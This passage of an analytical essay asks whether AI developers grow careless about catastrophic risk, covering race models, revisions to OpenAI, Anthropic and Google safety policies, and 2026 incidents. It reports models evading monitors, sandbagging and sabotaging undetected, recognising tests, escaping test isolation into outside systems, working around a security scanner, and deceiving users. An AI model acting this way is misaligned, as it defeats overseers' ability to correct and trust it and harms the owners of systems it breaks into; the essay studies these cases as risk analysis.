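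If the warnings are sincere, these executives have not forgotten the danger and keep building for some other reason. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expects competition to make firms release models even when they understand internally that very large harms are probable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly suggests that government officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. In the terms the ECB uses for banks, this is a change in risk tolerance rather than in perceived risk.

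### Races in which nobody misjudges the danger

Economists and philosophers have modeled how developers could create great danger even when they estimate it correctly. An early paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much the team minds losing to a rival.

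Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, and this costs it ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams and μ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

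Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

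Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Lower enmity makes it safer, and so does a higher μ, because a team then gains less by cutting corners on safety. The race is safest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its choice is. Suppose instead that μ and *e* equal 1, and that two teams with no information about capabilities believe cutting safety is only four fifths as dangerous as it is. The same calculation then gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75 percent chance of disaster. Four teams that judge the danger correctly would also choose 0.25, so an outsider who saw only the low safety level couldn't tell whether the developers were myopic or faced more rivals.

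Gan's model separates the reasons for racing. A developer accepts another month of delay if it reduces the hazard by enough, and Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. If a single rule set the pace for all three developers, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent a month, the rate at which they discount later profits. A racing developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent. The chance of taking the market from its rivals adds 7.5 percentage points. Racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while under the single rule development takes 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

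Gan's model shows that developers who know the hazard can create far more of it than they would jointly choose. It can't show that real competition is as strong as the model assumes, because Gan chose that strength to make the race last 18 months. A careful developer has little influence in the model, because if it adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way. An agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

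*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that know the hazard at every level of technology and decide when to stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes further than a firm that kept wrongly assuming its rival was about to stop. If they learn of a stop only after a long delay, they may race until disaster is certain. Information about a rival can therefore make a race safer. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in their model choose only once, whereas these firms can respond when a rival stops.

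*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which two firms can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The paper mainly studies equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state of technology and safety. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low. When the hazard is high, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, and in between both are possible. Disaster myopia could therefore lead the firms to abandon restraint that had been in their own interest, if it made both believe that a high hazard was low.

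### What would show an unjustified fall

A race with weak safeguards is thus poor evidence of disaster myopia. Better evidence would have to start with developers' beliefs. The same people would need to estimate, on at least two dates, the chance of the same event over the same length of time and for models of a stated capability. Otherwise the average estimate could fall because worried staff had left, or because people had begun to use "catastrophe" to mean something worse.

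The estimates would then have to fall further than the evidence justified. Suppose a developer gives a 20 percent chance to Gan's dangerous scenario and an 80 percent chance to development being safe. Fifteen quiet months are certain if development is safe and 71 percent likely if it is dangerous, so Bayes' rule lowers the 20 percent to 15. A fall to 5 percent would require evidence almost five times as likely in the safe case as in the dangerous one. The quiet months alone are not strong enough evidence for that, though good results from a new method of controlling models might be.

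The timing of changes in the estimates would help separate myopia from learning. The availability heuristic is a good explanation if estimates jump after a frightening incident and then sink back although nobody has fixed its cause, but a poor one if they fall after a safety breakthrough and stay there during uneventful months. Researchers could also compare staff who dealt with a serious incident with colleagues hired later who have read the same reports. Lower estimates among the newcomers would suggest that institutional memory is fading.

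A developer's reasons for weakening a safeguard matter too. If it says a rival has already done so, and its own estimate of the danger has not changed, it is behaving like the careful lender who matches a careless one. If it says the danger has shrunk, outsiders should ask what evidence changed its mind, and whether informed people with no stake in the company changed theirs. If they did not, that would be suspicious but not conclusive, since pay can also distort beliefs.

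Before each release, a developer could record how many incidents of a given severity it expects, and outsiders could check whether its forecasts are regularly too optimistic. Like the test that Bhojraj and colleagues ran on banks' loss forecasts, this would reveal little about how developers judge the chance of a rare disaster. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against the outcome in time for the result to be useful.

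## What AI developers' risk estimates and safety rules have done

A developer that releases a model it would once have held back resembles a myopic bank only if it believes, without good evidence, that the danger is smaller. It may instead have good evidence for that belief, or see the same danger as before and be willing to accept more of it. It may also have weakened its rules because its rivals' rules are weaker.

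These cases are hard to tell apart from developers' documents because safety frameworks mainly address capabilities rather than probabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists capability thresholds in nine developers' policies, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. A developer's ratings and rules therefore show what it thinks a model can do and what it has promised to do in response, but not how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

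### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework and announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. OpenAI said it would make an adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed, publicly admitting that it was making the adjustment, and judging that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

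The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose each of five developers has a 0.2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe with strict safeguards and a 1 percent chance with loose ones. The total risk is about 1 percent a year if all five are strict and 1.8 percent if one loosens its safeguards. A second developer that does so raises the total from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, an increase of 44 percent. The fifth raises it from 4.2 to 5 percent, an increase of only 19 percent. Each developer that loosens its safeguards therefore makes it easier for the next to argue that its own contribution hardly matters, although together the five raise the risk from 1 to 5 percent.

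Google also wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

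Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would no longer be able to study how to make AI safe. PC Gamer quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

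Careful lenders face the same problem in a boom, and the argument for continuing has some merit. A developer that stops may lose the staff, money and influence it would need to make anyone else's models safer. But as long as one rival is less careful, a developer can use the same argument to justify continuing at any level of danger, whether the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent or 20 percent.

Anthropic also had a reason to change its policy that would have applied even without competitors. It wrote that more than two years of experience had taught it about the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, considered the original strategy of specific commitments a mistake and preferred aspirational goals. Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust,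 because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

The revision also added obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has sections on producing regular risk reports, publishing them and having outsiders review them. These obligations may help people see the danger, but they do not require Anthropic to stop when it is high. In the terms bank supervisors used in the 1980s, the policy moved some way from a limit towards "measure and confront".

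None of these explanations is that AI had become safer. If they are sincere, Anthropic loosened its rule in version 3.0 because of competition, and partly because it changed its mind about how to write rules, not because of disaster myopia. One test would be whether Anthropic tightens the rule again when its competitors tighten theirs. It should if competition caused the loosening, but a company that simply tolerates more risk would have no reason to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, but it took effect on July 8, before OpenAI tightened its safeguards that summer.

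### Precautions taken without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give people dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models, and it had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give such help. The protections included tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

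About a week before the release, however, version 2.2 of the policy narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection of the weights against some insiders. Anthropic applied its stricter level before it had to, but only after making that level somewhat easier to meet.

OpenAI took a similar precaution later in 2025. It treated GPT-5 as High risk in biology, although it wrote in the model's system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm (copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents). Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk.

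In these decisions, both developers treated an unconfirmed danger as if it were real, which is the opposite of the threshold heuristic. They did so during a quiet period, when disaster myopia should have made them less cautious.

### Rising ratings and the risk that remains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model with a High capability needs enough safeguards to make the risk of releasing it acceptable, and a model with a Critical capability also needs them during development. The table shows how OpenAI rated its models in 2026, in order of release. AI self-improvement means the ability to speed up AI research.

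| Model | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | High | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High |

In March 2026, OpenAI introduced its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). Six months later, it gave its first Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the rating on tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. A company losing sight of the danger would be unlikely to publish such ratings, particularly since each higher rating obliges it to do more.

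However, the ratings describe a model's abilities before OpenAI adds safeguards, while the decision to release it depends on the risk that remains afterwards. OpenAI describes that risk in nearly the same words each time. The GPT-5.6 system card refers to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and two days before releasing Astra the company judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Readers cannot tell from these phrases whether the remaining risk had risen or fallen.

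In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41 to 8.5 percent, almost a fivefold improvement. But if each successful request to Astra could do five times as much damage, the expected damage would be slightly higher than before. Safeguards can therefore improve a great deal while the remaining risk stays the same. This example doesn't estimate the actual danger, because OpenAI has further defenses behind the refusals and real attackers differ from testers.

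OpenAI did lower one estimate with supporting evidence when it called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. In simulated hacking tests where models could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

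The same overview reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, which is a reason to be careful with these results. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI noted that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these tests. Even so, a model that is better at hiding could receive fewer flags without behaving better.

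This part of the danger seems to have grown again with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, where OpenAI reported scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. The new model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognize them.

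OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. It knew about the problem, since it had published the findings itself. Either it thought the new safeguards made up for the weaker monitoring, or it accepted somewhat more risk than before. Outsiders could tell which only if the system card gave the remaining risk as a number, or at least ranked it against the previous model's.

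Similarly, when OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September, it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to that model's card (OpenAI, 2026). Readers can therefore compare later models with Astra on the same tests.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced, the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

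The break-in happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI had expected the greatest danger elsewhere. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was models in internal use and its most advanced training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

This is the clearest case in the record of a developer underestimating a danger, but it does not establish disaster myopia, in which a calm period lowers estimates of risk. OpenAI may never have thought evaluations were very dangerous.

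In response, OpenAI stopped some work at once, paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to require monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Like the shock premium, monitoring is a burden that a less careful rival can avoid in every year without a disaster.

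OpenAI's rules also affected a model that had played no part in the break-in. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still under development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. OpenAI therefore followed a costly rule before it was certain that the rule applied, and without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

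OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, ten days after announcing that it was on hold, and released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. This short delay may have been enough, but OpenAI made that judgment itself. Under its framework, an internal group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, with oversight from a committee of the board.

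On September 20, after the repairs, monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes this second pause and the controls that followed, including a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. In another case, OpenAI paused internal use of a new model that had openly worked around a security scanner to finish its task.

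Developers other than OpenAI also had such failures. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that they were not. In October it reported further unintended actions on real websites and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

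The incidents clearly changed how OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests, but their effect on written rules came more slowly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposed that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

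Tighter rules after an incident are consistent with both Bayesian learning and the availability heuristic. The two could be distinguished only later, if the precautions faded during a quiet period for no good reason, which would suggest the availability heuristic.

That quiet period may not come soon. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's agents had escaped from test environments in at least 80 incidents.

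### The release that OpenAI gave up

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

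OpenAI described the model as state-of-the-art in several fields, including software engineering and science. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, acknowledges that the company's demand for stronger evidence slows releases, but says that it also gives the company more confidence to proceed.

The decision is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, of the kind Trout described, because customers do not want a model that deceives them or takes actions they did not ask for. A better test would be a decision about a model that pleased its users but carried a small risk of disaster that they would not notice in ordinary use.

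The delay also turned out to be short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have. But OpenAI could not have known this in September, and even a few weeks matter when rivals release models every few months.

The shelved release and the two training pauses are evidence against the common claim that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested this. OpenAI slowed down by itself several times in 2026 and stayed near the front of the field, but it does not seem to think a company could do so for a year. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors.

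OpenAI makes that argument in *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 30 proposal for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, and its own recent models had been getting harder to monitor. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

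### Outside evaluators

Most of this record comes from the developers themselves, who choose the tests, interpret the results and decide how much to publish. In the autumn of 2026 they began to let outsiders see more. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

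These evaluators can see evidence that other outsiders can't, so they could judge whether it justifies a lower estimate of a danger, a question that system cards leave open. But they have had only a few weeks, so their work can't yet show a trend. If they work beside developers for years, they may also come to share their outlook, as bank supervisors have sometimes shared the optimism of a boom. Good information also won't be enough if nobody acts on it. Citigroup's federal examiners correctly concluded that its risk managers lacked authority, but they did so in 2008, which was too late.

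### Which explanation fits

Anthropic's 2026 revision and the clauses at OpenAI and Google are the best evidence that developers loosen their safety rules, or allow themselves to, when rivals are less careful. OpenAI has so far only reserved the power to loosen its rules, and its requirements became stricter in 2026. It had real evidence for its lower estimate of misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra, though less than the scores suggest. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra despite weaker monitoring may reflect a greater tolerance for risk.

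The documents contain no clear example of a developer lowering its estimate of catastrophic risk without evidence. This is only weakly reassuring, because they also contain no series of estimates over time that would show such a drop.

Google's decisions are the hardest to interpret. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its framework tracks, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its pre-release tests. The two companies had access to much the same research, so at least one of these choices must have depended on something else, such as a different view of who should handle the problem. Neither choice shows how likely the company thought the harm was.

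The timing partly fits disaster myopia. OpenAI's clause on rivals and Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment both came before the break-ins of July 2026, and the strictest new safeguards came afterward. But both companies also took precautions in 2025, during the same calm period, and competition can explain why they loosened their rules even if they thought their models were as dangerous as before.
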